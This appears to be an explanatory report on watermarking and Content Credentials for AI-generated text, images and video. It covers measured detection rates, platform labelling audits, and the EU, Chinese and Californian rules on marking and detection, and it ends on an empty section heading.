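The watermark affected prose quality no more than changing the random seed did. An AI judge comparing marked and unmarked answers preferred the marked ones 50.1% of the time for Gemma and 51.5% for Llama, counting ties as half. Gemma's marked programs passed their tests 61.8% of the time, compared with 61.4% for unmarked ones. Llama's pass rate fell from 63.8% without the watermark to 60.7% with it, a small but measurable loss. Many users had complained that the watermark would ruin Claude's code. These results suggest their fears were largely exaggerated, at least for this version of the method.

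Detection was much less impressive. The researchers set the false-positive rate at 1%:

| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked prose found at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose found at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| Separation of marked and unmarked prose | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Separation of marked and unmarked code | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The last two rows give the chance that a randomly chosen marked answer scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Guessing would give 0.5, so detection on code was barely better than chance. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. The programs were also short, with fewer than 1% of Gemma's reaching 200 tokens.

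These figures apply to the published method, not to Gemini or Claude. Anthropic may use different settings. The researchers used a simple average of the scores, and the trained detector in the open-source release might do better. OpenAI's 80% at 200 tokens looks twice as good as the researchers' 39%, but the models, subjects and detectors all differed. A fair comparison would need the same texts, the same error rates and the companies' cooperation.

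If the 39% detection rate were typical, a clean result on a short text would be weak evidence that a person wrote it. Suppose half of a collection of 200-token answers came from people and the other half from one model with this watermark. A clean result would lower the chance that an answer was AI-made from 50% to about 38%. Coverage is complete in this example because every AI answer carries a mark that the detector can read, so the weak result is due entirely to missed marks.

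### What separate detectors cost the person checking

In practice, someone with a suspicious text rarely knows which model might have written it. They would have to obtain access to each company's detector and run the text through all of them. As with images, the false alarms add up. If ten independent detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, the chance that at least one flags a given human text is

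1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

Suppose a college checks 1,000 short answers, 900 written by humans and 100 by the ten companies' models. If each detector finds 39% of its own company's texts, the college will flag about 86 human answers and 44 AI-made ones, so two-thirds of the flagged students will have done their own work.

The college could bring the combined false-alarm rate back to 1% by demanding stronger evidence from each detector, so that each wrongly flags only about 0.1% of human texts. The detectors would then miss more watermarked text. In the earlier example with 200 choices between "overcast" and "grey", detection would fall from about 89% to about two-thirds. A person who checks ten companies' marks therefore has to accept either more false alarms or more misses than a person who checks one.

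A student whose answer was flagged might also be unable to repeat the check. Nemecek and colleagues point out that the company sets its detector's threshold, decides who may use it and rules on disputes about its results. An accused person can therefore challenge a finding only through the company that made it.

Text written by several models is even harder to check. If someone drafts a report with ChatGPT and asks Claude to revise it, the result may contain part of each company's watermark, with neither part strong enough to detect. Nemecek and colleagues say that how to check such text is an open question.

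One proposal is a common interface that returns a score from every company's detector, with stated error rates, while the companies keep their own methods and keys. This would remove the need for separate applications and repeated uploads, but it would not solve the false-alarm problem unless the thresholds were also adjusted for the number of detectors. The interface's operator could make that adjustment because it would receive all the scores, which a teacher with ten separate verdicts would not have.

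### Should anyone be able to run a text detector?

OpenAI has a public checker for images and audio but restricts text detection because of missed watermarks and false positives. Google's researchers give another reason for secrecy in the case of images, arguing that open access to a detector would help attackers remove or forge watermarks.

*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) compares attackers who have no access to a watermark detector with attackers who receive either a yes-or-no answer or detailed scores. Detailed scores made it much easier to remove and forge watermarks, enough to rule out a fully transparent detector. A yes-or-no answer helped modestly with removal and hardly at all with forgery.

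Attackers can often remove text watermarks without any detector, so keeping detectors secret protects less than it might seem to. Milis and colleagues also see benefits in public detectors. Any platform could build them into its own checks, and someone who received an email could find out whether an AI agent wrote it without first applying to the agent's developer.

The proposed compromise divides the watermark between two keys. The company publishes a detector for one key and keeps the other key private. An attacker who relies on the public detector disturbs the public half more than the private half, and the company can test for the mismatch. This test caught most of the forgeries in the main experiments but was less effective against attackers who anticipated it.

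The division also weakens the public check. If only half of the words carry the public mark, the average excess in the score is halved, and a passage has to be about four times as long for the same confidence, which is a serious drawback for short texts. Most of the researchers work at Meta, whose TextSeal already uses two keys, so their proposal suits their own system particularly well, though they also tried it on a version of SynthID-Text.

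These findings complicate the request by Nemecek and colleagues for detectors that report scores. Outside researchers need scores to measure how often a detector fails, but scores also help attackers the most. A company could give the public a yes-or-no answer, limit repeated queries, and reserve the scores for accredited auditors. This would not resolve OpenAI's concern about errors, because a wrong "yes" can harm a student or job applicant even if nobody has attacked the detector. A company would need to publish the detector's error rates by length and type of text before opening it to the public, and decline to give results for passages that are too short.

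## Content Credentials and the platforms that must preserve them

Watermarks for text and images depend on secret keys, so the company that holds a key decides who can check for the mark. But anyone can read Content Credentials, a standard for pictures, video and audio. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) traces the standard to 2021, when six companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began developing it together. By February 2026, more than 6,000 members and affiliates supported it, according to Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*. But the standard helps viewers only if the companies that handle a file keep its credentials or pass on the information in them.

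### What the record contains and how software checks it

C2PA calls the record a manifest. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), explains that a manifest can include whether AI generated or edited the content, which app or device was used, and who signed the record and when. An image generator adds the hash, signs the manifest with its company's private key and attaches a certificate linking the matching public key to the company's name. It then embeds the manifest in the image file.

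A checking tool looks for the manifest, confirms the signature with the public key, and checks the certificate against a list of trusted signers. It then recalculates the image's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. The trusted list matters because anyone can create a key pair and a certificate with OpenAI's name on it. The signature would be mathematically correct, but the certificate would not trace back to anyone on the list. C2PA's certification programme, which began in 2025, keeps the list up to date.

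If someone edits the image in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a second manifest describing the edit. The new manifest lists the original image as an "ingredient" and contains a hash of the edited version and the signature of the program's maker. A reader can then trace the file back from its latest edit to the generator. Websites can also add to this history. *Drupal and C2PA* (Pagano, 2026) describes add-ons for the Drupal publishing system that read an uploaded image's record and sign the copies the site publishes.

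A valid result shows who signed the manifest and that the protected parts of the file have not changed since, but not that the signer's statements are true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) also demonstrates security flaws in the system. In one case, a user got a Nikon camera to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025, but C2PA does not require verification tools to check for revocations. Months later, Adobe's tool still accepted the signature, while another tool rejected it. The researchers also changed the location data in a Google Pixel photograph without breaking the signature, because the hash did not cover that part of the file.

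Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on the system for journalism or legal evidence. Their findings are serious for a photographer who needs to prove that a picture is real, but matter less when companies label their own output honestly. In that case, the more common problem is that no record reaches the viewer.

A hash comparison gives an exact result, unlike watermark detection, which is statistical. But a program can delete a manifest without changing any pixels, which is the standard's main disadvantage compared with a watermark.

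### From the generator to the viewer

When someone makes a picture with an AI tool, retouches it in an editing program and posts it on a social network, its Content Credentials record can disappear or go unused at five points.

Some generators never attach Content Credentials to their output. In March 2026, Indicator reported that Meta did not seem to add them to pictures from its meta.ai site, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. OpenAI's video app Sora added them, but The Washington Post noted that the version for software developers did not.

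Saving the file can also remove the record. A journalist at The Decoder, a technology news site, found that Sora's download button preserved it, but right-clicking the same video and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without it.

An editing program may not support the Content Credentials standard. If it leaves the old manifest in the file, the hash no longer matches the edited content, and if it writes a new file without a manifest, the credentials are lost. Even a program that supports the standard may fail to record AI content that the user pastes in from elsewhere.

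When the user posts the picture, the social network may resize or compress it, which breaks the hash, and many networks also delete the metadata. A network can read the manifest before making these changes and add its own label, which can preserve the information even if the manifest is lost.

Finally, the viewer may not notice the label. LinkedIn puts a "CR" badge on the image, and clicking it shows the tool, the date and the organisation that issued the record, as DAIDAC's *Can We Trust AI Labels?* explains. Other labels are harder to find. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) found that only 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible. The rest were in the post's description, one or two clicks away.

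These losses multiply. If each of the five points passes on 90% of the records it receives, the information reaches the viewer in about 59% of cases (0.9⁵). One weak point also limits the whole chain. If social networks passed on only a third of the records they received, at most a third would reach viewers, even if every other point passed on all of them.

### What platforms did with AI-made files

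Early tests suggested that platforms were a weak point. In October 2025 Indicator reported that it had posted 516 AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and that the platforms had labelled 169 of them, about 33%. Pinterest did best, with 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

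That month The Washington Post posted one Sora video, with its record intact, on eight platforms. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was "altered or synthetic content", in a note in the description. One video is too few to estimate a labelling rate, but it is unlikely that all eight platforms removed the record by accident.

Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved.

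The IPTC, a standards body for the news media, found a pattern in these failures. Google and OpenAI used different versions of C2PA, and Pinterest recognised only OpenAI's simpler records. Meta marked its images in an older metadata field that the IPTC maintains. Instagram seemed to read that field but not C2PA, and LinkedIn did the reverse.

The most recent test, by Rijsbosch and colleagues, covered more generators. On 21 September 2026 they used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted all the files on Instagram, TikTok and X, and only the videos on YouTube, for a total of 59 uploads. When they checked a day later, the platforms had automatically labelled 36 of the uploads (61%). Six of the ten tools had added Content Credentials, and the other four had added only ordinary metadata or a visible logo.

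| Uploads labelled | With Content Credentials | Without | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 11 of 11 | 3 of 6 | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | 7 of 11 | 3 of 6 | 10 of 17 |
| X | 7 of 11 | 0 of 6 | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 5 of 8 |
| **Total** | **28 of 38 (74%)** | **8 of 21 (38%)** | **36 of 59 (61%)** |

Files with Content Credentials were about twice as likely to receive a label, but these are small numbers. The files also had ordinary metadata and, in some cases, a SynthID watermark, so it is unclear which mark each platform used.

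Instagram's improvement since March looks too large to be chance. Part of it may come from differences between the tests. Indicator found that even the device used for uploading affected the result.

The researchers also downloaded their posts where they could. Most of the original records were missing from the downloaded copies, although Google's and OpenAI's checkers could still recognise those companies' files. TikTok was the only platform that consistently attached a signed record of its own AI label to the downloaded copy, so if someone reposts that copy elsewhere, the next platform has a record it can read.

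All these tests used files that nobody had tried to disguise. To see what happens to ordinary posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched the four platforms for terms such as "war" and "flood" and examined 400 of the results by hand. They identified 43 deepfakes, meaning realistic AI-made or manipulated content that a viewer could take for genuine. Only 14 (33%) had an AI label, counting labels that creators had added themselves. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 47%. The study's deepfakes, including some found by searching for AI-related terms, had a median of 160,000 views.

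The labelling rate for these deepfakes was roughly half the rate in the upload test. Their creators may have removed the record, copied the content from another site or used a tool that never added one. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, and only the first involves an intention to deceive.

### Can a watermark bring back a lost record?

C2PA addresses lost metadata by keeping a copy of the manifest in a database, where software can look it up using the content itself. The lookup can use a watermark containing the manifest's reference number or a perceptual fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the appearance of an image. Unlike a cryptographic hash, the fingerprint changes little when someone compresses the file, so a search can still find the original's entry.

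Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results that a checker could get from a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint. Only 20 gave high confidence that the file was the one the company had signed. In 16 of these, the file still had its matching manifest, so the other two methods were unnecessary. In the remaining four, the manifest was missing or did not match, but the watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file. No combination reached high confidence through a fingerprint alone, because different images can have similar fingerprints. Some combinations are much more common than others, so 20 in 60 is not a success rate.

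The requirement for a matching hash makes recovery less useful. Recovery can restore the manifest of a picture whose metadata a website has deleted, provided the website left the rest of the file alone. If the website also compressed the picture, the watermark may still lead to the right manifest, but the hash will not match and the result counts as low confidence.

The Microsoft researchers recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results. A social network that followed this advice would have to ignore many correct watermarks. Such caution makes sense for evidence in court, but on a social network, an AI label based on a less certain result may be better than no label if it comes with a clear explanation.

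Fingerprint searches also produce more false matches as the database grows. If a database holds *N* images and each comparison has a probability *f* of a false match, a search produces *Nf* false matches on average. With ten million images and a rate of one in ten million, that is one false match per search. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tested fingerprints at that false-match rate. The best method whose licence allowed commercial use found 65% of altered images. In a separate comparison on altered copies, watermarks and fingerprints together recovered the record for 69% of images.

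Recovery also brings back the problem of separate detectors. According to Kazempourradi and colleagues, C2PA's list of recovery methods had 53 entries in September 2026, including 44 watermarks. A file that has lost its manifest doesn't show which watermark to look for, and some watermark owners restrict access to their detectors.

### Real photographs with an AI label

Automatic labels can also discredit genuine pictures. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a real photograph, such as filling in a small patch of background. The tool correctly records that AI modified the image. If a platform reduces this record to an "AI" label, viewers may dismiss the real picture as fake. The same can happen by accident, because some photo apps use AI for minor touch-ups without the user realising.

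The proposed solution is to show viewers where the edit is, with a small copy of the original if possible, so that they can judge whether the change matters. This requires the full manifest, which platforms usually delete. Photographers defending a genuine picture therefore have as much reason to want the manifest preserved as people trying to identify fakes.

Platforms already have different rules for disputed labels. YouTube lets creators remove labels from its internal detection system but not labels from more reliable signals. TikTok does not let creators remove automatic labels, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026). X is testing labels that explain why its system flagged a post, partly so that creators can challenge them, according to *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026).

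The consequences of a mistake are also growing. In December 2026, Instagram announced that it would stop recommending realistic AI content that its creators had not labelled. The company admitted that its systems "may not always get this right" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*), and creators can ask for a review.

YouTube's distinction seems the most sensible of these approaches. A valid signed record is much stronger evidence than a statistical guess, so it should be harder to overrule. But even a perfect record cannot show whether an edit is important enough to label.

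### Is the obstacle the standard or the incentive to use it?

Companies have mostly replied to criticism by saying that adoption takes time, as Google told The Washington Post in 2025. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the records but sometimes used them only internally. He predicted that more platforms would start to display them.

Adoption has kept growing since then. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026), and the British government announced a trial in October in Government Communications' *Content Credentials*.

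The standard causes some of the failures, because generators use different versions of it and certified checking tools can disagree about the same file. But if these were the main obstacles, the platforms would tend to fail on the same files, and in September they did not. Instagram labelled every file that had Content Credentials. TikTok, which had joined the steering committee two months earlier, missed both OpenAI files and an image from the AI company Runway, all of which Instagram and X labelled. X left the coalition after Elon Musk bought it, yet it labelled as many of the files with Content Credentials as TikTok did.

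Of the 23 uploads without a label, 18 came from tools that had added machine-readable marks. If the platforms had acted on all of these marks, they would have labelled 54 of the 59 uploads (92%) with existing technology.

This evidence supports Brendan Quinn, the IPTC's managing director, who told Indicator that platforms "simply need the will to prioritize it". Platforms may lack that will partly because they earn money from engagement, and Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which people engaged less with posts that had an AI label. New EU rules that took effect between the March and September tests may be pushing platforms to act, but two tests with different methods cannot prove that the rules caused the improvement.

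Stronger incentives would help less with the deepfakes in ordinary posts, because a platform cannot read a record that has already been lost. But it can avoid adding to the problem by attaching a new record to every labelled file that leaves its service, as TikTok already does.

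## Laws in Europe, China and California that reach beyond one company

TikTok voluntarily attaches a new record to labelled files. China requires platforms to do much the same. From January 2027, California will ban large platforms from stripping provenance data, while the European Union only encourages platforms to keep it. The EU puts most of the burden on the companies that provide the generators. It has also given many of them a deadline for making their watermark detectors work together, which neither China nor California has done.

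| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | Article 50 of the AI Act | Labelling measures and national standard GB 45438-2025 | AI Transparency Act |
| Start | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 for generators; 1 January 2027 for large platforms |
| Providers with a duty to mark | All sizes | All sizes | Those with more than a million monthly users |
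| Media | Text, images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | Images, audio, video |
| Platforms | Encouraged to preserve marks | Must check uploads and label them | Must read, show and keep standard provenance data |
| Detector for outsiders | Required | Not required | Required |

### Article 50 and the content it leaves out

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-made. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), attributes this four-month delay to a late amendment, the Digital Omnibus.

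The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies. A company with a turnover of €10 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €300 million, and a small company with €2 million risks up to €60,000.

Marking AI-generated content satisfies the law only if there is also a way to detect the mark. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that people who come across the content must have some means of checking it. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

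The duty extends to companies outside the EU if they offer their systems there or if people in the EU use the output. A company that retrains someone else's system and offers it under its own name becomes a provider too. But incidental or unforeseeable use in the EU is not enough on its own. If a generator serves only customers in Brazil and one of its pictures spreads to Portugal, the provider would probably have no duty to mark it. So some AI content in Europe can remain unmarked even if every provider obeys the law.

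The Commission also excludes source code and its comments, single words, image captions and messages that only machines read. Excluding code makes little difference because text watermarks are barely detectable in code. The Act itself exempts systems that only assist with standard editing. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, gives spellchecking and format conversion as examples.

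The person or organisation that uses an AI system, called the "deployer", must put a visible label on deepfakes unless the use is purely personal and non-professional. So in many private posts, the only sign of AI that the law requires is the provider's hidden mark. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) notes that deployers also don't have to label older deepfakes retroactively.

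Under the AI Act, a social network that only hosts other people's content is neither a provider nor a deployer. The Commission "strongly" encourages such platforms to preserve marks, but the Act does not penalise them if they fail to. Garina points out that another EU law, the Digital Services Act, places separate obligations on very large platforms and search engines that spread deepfakes. The gap in the AI Act still matters because the tests on social networks found many files that had a readable mark but received no label.

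### What companies accept when they sign the Code

Article 50 sets goals without prescribing how companies should meet them. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, June 2026) sets out a method that companies can commit to follow. Signing is voluntary and does not conclusively prove compliance. It does make a company's position easier, because enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they keep to the Code, according to the European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).

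The Code requires two layers of marking, signed metadata and an invisible watermark, for images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs. It requires both because no single technique yet meets all of the law's requirements. If one is developed, a company may use it alone, provided it can prove that the technique works at least as well as the two layers.

Free-form text, which has nowhere to store metadata, needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. Text therefore has the fewest layers of protection, even though its watermarks are the least reliable. Products such as appliances that keep their output in a closed environment may also use a single layer.

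Under one commitment, if a user asks a signatory's tool to edit a picture that carries readable metadata from a rival's generator, the signatory must make its best efforts to preserve that metadata. This addresses one of the points between generator and viewer where a mark is easily lost. Signatories also may not offer or advertise tools for removing marks.

Detectors must be free for ordinary users, although a company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for unusually heavy use if its detector is expensive to run. Journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools, civil society groups and public authorities must get free access with no cap on requests. Google limits daily use of its public detector and bans bulk checking, so it needs to offer these groups another form of access.

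Social networks are not among the groups that get unlimited free access to the detectors. The Code only encourages signatories to make their detectors available inside platforms. Scanning every upload therefore still depends on private agreements.

Companies may restrict text detectors to verified experts until the technology improves, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Some of the other rules would help a student or journalist in a dispute. Users can download a signed result that includes the time and a hash of the file, to show later exactly what the detector reported. A replacement detector must still recognise the old marks, and a company that closes down must give its detector to the authorities.

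The Code sets no minimum detection rate. Signatories have to test their marks against compression, cropping, paraphrasing, printing and scanning, and deliberate attack, but they may use their own tests until recognised benchmarks exist. Garina considers the lack of common benchmarks one of the main unresolved issues. Two companies could both report good results from tests so different that the results can't be compared.

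### One picture, four routes to a detector

Measure 3.4 of the Code deals with separate detectors. Signed metadata already has a common standard, so signatories must use it from the start. Because watermarks have no common standard, signatories must publish instructions for using their detectors straight away and make those detectors interoperable by at least one of four routes by 2 February 2027.

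A journalist might receive a picture of a flooded railway station that came from a signatory's generator, after a messaging app has deleted the metadata. The watermark is intact, but the journalist does not know which company put it there.

With a standard interface, all participating companies accept the same type of query and answer in the same format. The journalist uploads the picture to one checking site, which passes it to the companies' detectors, and one of them reports a mark. The companies keep their keys and decoders secret, but the journalist has to trust every company that receives the picture. The Code reduces this risk by requiring detectors to delete uploads immediately. It also encourages designs in which the user sends only a derivative of the picture that does not reveal what it shows.

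Sending every picture to every detector is also wasteful. A site that checks a million pictures a day with 50 participating detectors would need 50 million detector runs a day. It would also get more false alarms. If each detector independently flagged 0.1% of unmarked pictures by mistake, about 4.9% of real photographs would set off at least one of the 50.

A signpost, a second mark that anyone can read, avoids most of these queries by identifying the right detector. It can be tiny, since seven bits can distinguish 128 companies. The journalist's software reads the signpost and sends the picture to a single company, whose main watermark remains secret. Forging a signpost on a real photograph would achieve little if the journalist waits for the detector's result, which would show no watermark.

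Removing a signpost is probably easier than removing a secret mark, since an attacker can check at once whether the attempt worked. Once the signpost is gone, the journalist can't tell whether the picture ever had one. Suppose that signposts survive in 90% of marked pictures and that the site queries all 50 detectors whenever it finds none. A marked picture then needs 5.9 queries on average (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50), but an ordinary photograph always needs 50. If half of the pictures are unmarked, the average is about 28, so signposts save less than half of the queries. Stopping when the site finds no signpost would save nearly all of them but miss a tenth of the marked pictures, even with perfect detectors.

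According to Freshfields, an earlier draft of the Code would have required a publicly readable watermark on images, audio and video. The final version made it one option among several. A journalist can therefore infer less from the absence of such a watermark, because even an unaltered picture from a signatory may never have had one.

A consortium would run one shared detector. The journalist uploads the picture once and has to trust only the operator. The companies have to trust the operator much more, since it needs either their decoders or a watermark they all use, and a leak could expose many companies' marks at once. But the operator sees every score, so it can adjust the thresholds to control false alarms. The members share the cost, but first they have to agree on who runs the detector and who pays. Any signatory, including a small firm, must be able to join.

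Google's detector, which recognises marks from four companies, is technically close to this, but Google alone controls it. To meet the Code's conditions, it would have to be open to all signatories and work with other detection systems. National authorities may eventually have to decide whether a service owned by one member counts as a consortium's.

The remaining route is any other solution with comparable interoperability. Companies could, for example, release their detectors as software and let one program combine them. The picture would never leave the journalist's laptop, and nobody would have to pay for servers. However, attackers would have the detectors too, so this approach would have to wait for a good watermark that anyone can check but only its owner can create.

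A signpost combined with a standard interface looks like the most practical choice. Companies would keep their secrets, and most marked pictures would go to only one detector. This fits the Code, under which companies that use the interface should first read any available signpost to avoid unnecessary queries. A consortium would limit false alarms better, but rival companies may struggle to set one up by February.

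Signatories can choose different routes. The Commission planned to launch two task forces of signatories in September 2026 to share good practice and improve the technology, but as of 18 November it had announced no common choice on its page for signatories. If Google formed a consortium, Meta used signposts and Anthropic adopted a standard interface, a checking site would have to support all three systems. That would be easier than dealing with each company separately, but well short of a common detector. The Code also commits signatories to adopting better interoperability standards as they emerge, so their initial arrangements could change.

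### Who is inside the Code

On 18 November 2026 the European Commission listed 103 signatories to the section for providers, up from 95 in September. Another section, for organisations that publish AI content, had 219. Of the 266 organisations on the two lists, 56 had signed both sections.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the providers' section, as have the image company Black Forest Labs and the video company Synthesia. The list does not include xAI, Midjourney, ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Adobe or the music generator Suno. Apple, ElevenLabs, Nvidia and Kakao have agreed to use Google's SynthID watermark, but they are not on the list either and so have not promised to make detection interoperable.

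The number of signatories is a poor measure of coverage, because Lufthansa and the Barcelona Provincial Council each count as much as OpenAI. The share of AI-made content that comes from signatories' systems would be more useful, but nobody publishes it.

Suppose, as before, that half of a collection of files is AI-made and that detectors find 95% of the marks they can read. If someone checks only one company's marks, and that company made 30% of the AI files, a file with no detected mark still has about a 42% chance of being AI-made. If all signatories together made 60% of the AI files, interoperable detection would lower that chance to 30%. Adding enough other companies to cover 90% would lower it to 13%. Under these assumptions, bringing in the absent companies would reduce the chance more than meeting the February deadline would.

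Article 50 also binds companies that have not signed the Code. The European Commission says that these providers must demonstrate that their own measures are adequate, and that different national authorities will assess them individually. They are not subject to the Code's February deadline but must still meet the law's interoperability requirement. The Code could also raise the standard they are held to. At present, xAI or Midjourney could argue that interoperable watermark detection is not technically feasible. That argument will become much harder to make if a hundred signatories have achieved it, because the law also takes account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

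### China's common label and its checks at upload

China's Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies issued their labelling measures in March 2025, together with a compulsory national standard. Both took effect on 1 September that year. They require visible labels on content that could confuse or mislead the public, and hidden labels in the metadata of generated files.

The standard prescribes a metadata field called "AIGC", short for AI-generated content. The field records that the file is AI-made, the provider's name or code, and a reference number for the content. Because every provider uses the same field, a platform needs only one metadata reader to recognise files from all of them, and the companies do not need to share keys or route queries.

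Platforms then have to check what users upload. If the metadata identifies a file as AI-made, the platform must tell viewers. If the metadata is missing but the user declares the content to be AI-made, the platform labels it as possibly generated. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible AI label or other traces of generation, it labels the file as suspected AI content. The platform also adds its own name and reference number to the metadata, so the record can grow as the file moves between services.

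These grades suit the evidence better than a simple "AI" label would, since a provider's record is more trustworthy than a statistical guess. Unlike Article 50, they also assign some responsibility for files that arrive without a mark. But the last category depends on error-prone detectors, and a false suspicion can harm someone who posted a real photograph.

The scheme's main weakness is its reliance on metadata. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them, and a screenshot removes the AIGC field as it would any other metadata. The standard allows security information in the field but does not require the certified signatures that Content Credentials rely on, so the field is also easier to forge than Content Credentials. The measures prohibit maliciously deleting, altering or forging labels, which may deter a business with an address in China but probably not an anonymous fraudster.

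Users can also ask a provider for a file without the visible label, though the hidden label stays in the file. The provider may agree if it has explained the user's own labelling duties, and it must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

### California's law and the platforms in 2027

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024. An amendment the following year moved the start date from January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms. The Act applies to generators that are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly users, but it does not cover text.

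Providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, audio and video. The disclosure must contain the company's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, and it must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. Providers must also offer users an optional visible label and give the public a free tool that recognises content from their own system. The Act sets no deadline for combining these tools, so Californians could end up with a separate detector for each large provider.

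The Act reaches companies that license a provider's system. The provider must require them, in the licence, to preserve the system's ability to add the hidden disclosure. If the provider learns that a licensee has disabled this ability, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

From January 2027, social networks, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users will have to check the content they distribute for provenance data. They must tell users when reliable data shows that AI generated or substantially altered a file. They must also let users inspect the data, and must not knowingly remove it. Camera makers will have separate duties starting in 2028.

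The platform duties cover only data that follows the widely adopted specifications of an established standards body, which in practice mainly means Content Credentials. A platform would not have to look for a company's secret watermark, even if it is the only mark left in the file.

The September 2026 test by Rijsbosch and colleagues gives a rough idea of what this could achieve. If the platforms had labelled every file that carried Content Credentials, they would have labelled 46 of the 59 uploads (78%) instead of 36. Nobody had tried to disguise these files, so 78% is an upper limit for ordinary posts.

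The Act also faces pressure from the federal government. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also asked the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including those that might violate the constitutional right to free speech by forcing companies to disclose information. A law that compels disclosure is an obvious candidate for a challenge. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. That would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

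### Early evidence of compliance

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators before the European duty applied and found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38% of them. In the September 2026 test, six of ten tools added Content Credentials. The samples and criteria differ too much to measure a trend, but both results suggest that marking was far from universal.

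The four tools without Content Credentials would not have met the Code's requirement for signed metadata, but they may not have broken European law in September, because systems already on the market had until December to comply. Indicator's August finding that seven of thirteen providers appeared to have no dedicated public detector does not prove violations either. California's law had no such grace period, but some of those providers may fall below its threshold or generate only text.

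The marking of text is better evidence that Article 50 has changed companies' behaviour. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that, as the duty took effect, Anthropic set out its plans for marking Claude's text. OpenAI's decision to watermark ChatGPT's text only for eligible users in the EU is stronger evidence. The law is the most plausible explanation for that limit, since the same model can write for a user in Paris or in New York.

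It is less certain whether European authorities will pursue companies that ignore the duty. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement of the AI Act as a whole. The AI Office, which oversees the Act for the Commission, had only about 40 people in its safety unit. That unit deals mainly with other risks, and national authorities have their own staff, so the figure is an imperfect guide to the enforcement of Article 50. But checking watermarks takes technical expertise, and an authority without it would have to rely largely on what companies report about themselves.

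In China, large platforms including WeChat, Douyin and Weibo introduced labelling features around the September 2025 deadline. In June 2025, the Cyberspace Administration had announced that a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 apps and other AI products and removed about 960,000 items. The campaign targeted missing labels along with many other offences, and the number of cases involving labels cannot be worked out from the totals. The totals also measure the regulator's activity rather than the share of AI content that is correctly labelled. Measuring that share would require an independent audit like those of Western platforms.

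California leaves enforcement to its attorney general and to city and county lawyers. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A provider that went a year without a detector would owe about $1.8 million if the court counted one violation a day. That could hurt a small company, but a company with billions in revenue might treat it as a cost of doing business. The European maximum is 3% of turnover, which such a company would find much harder to ignore.

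### What compulsion can achieve, and at what price

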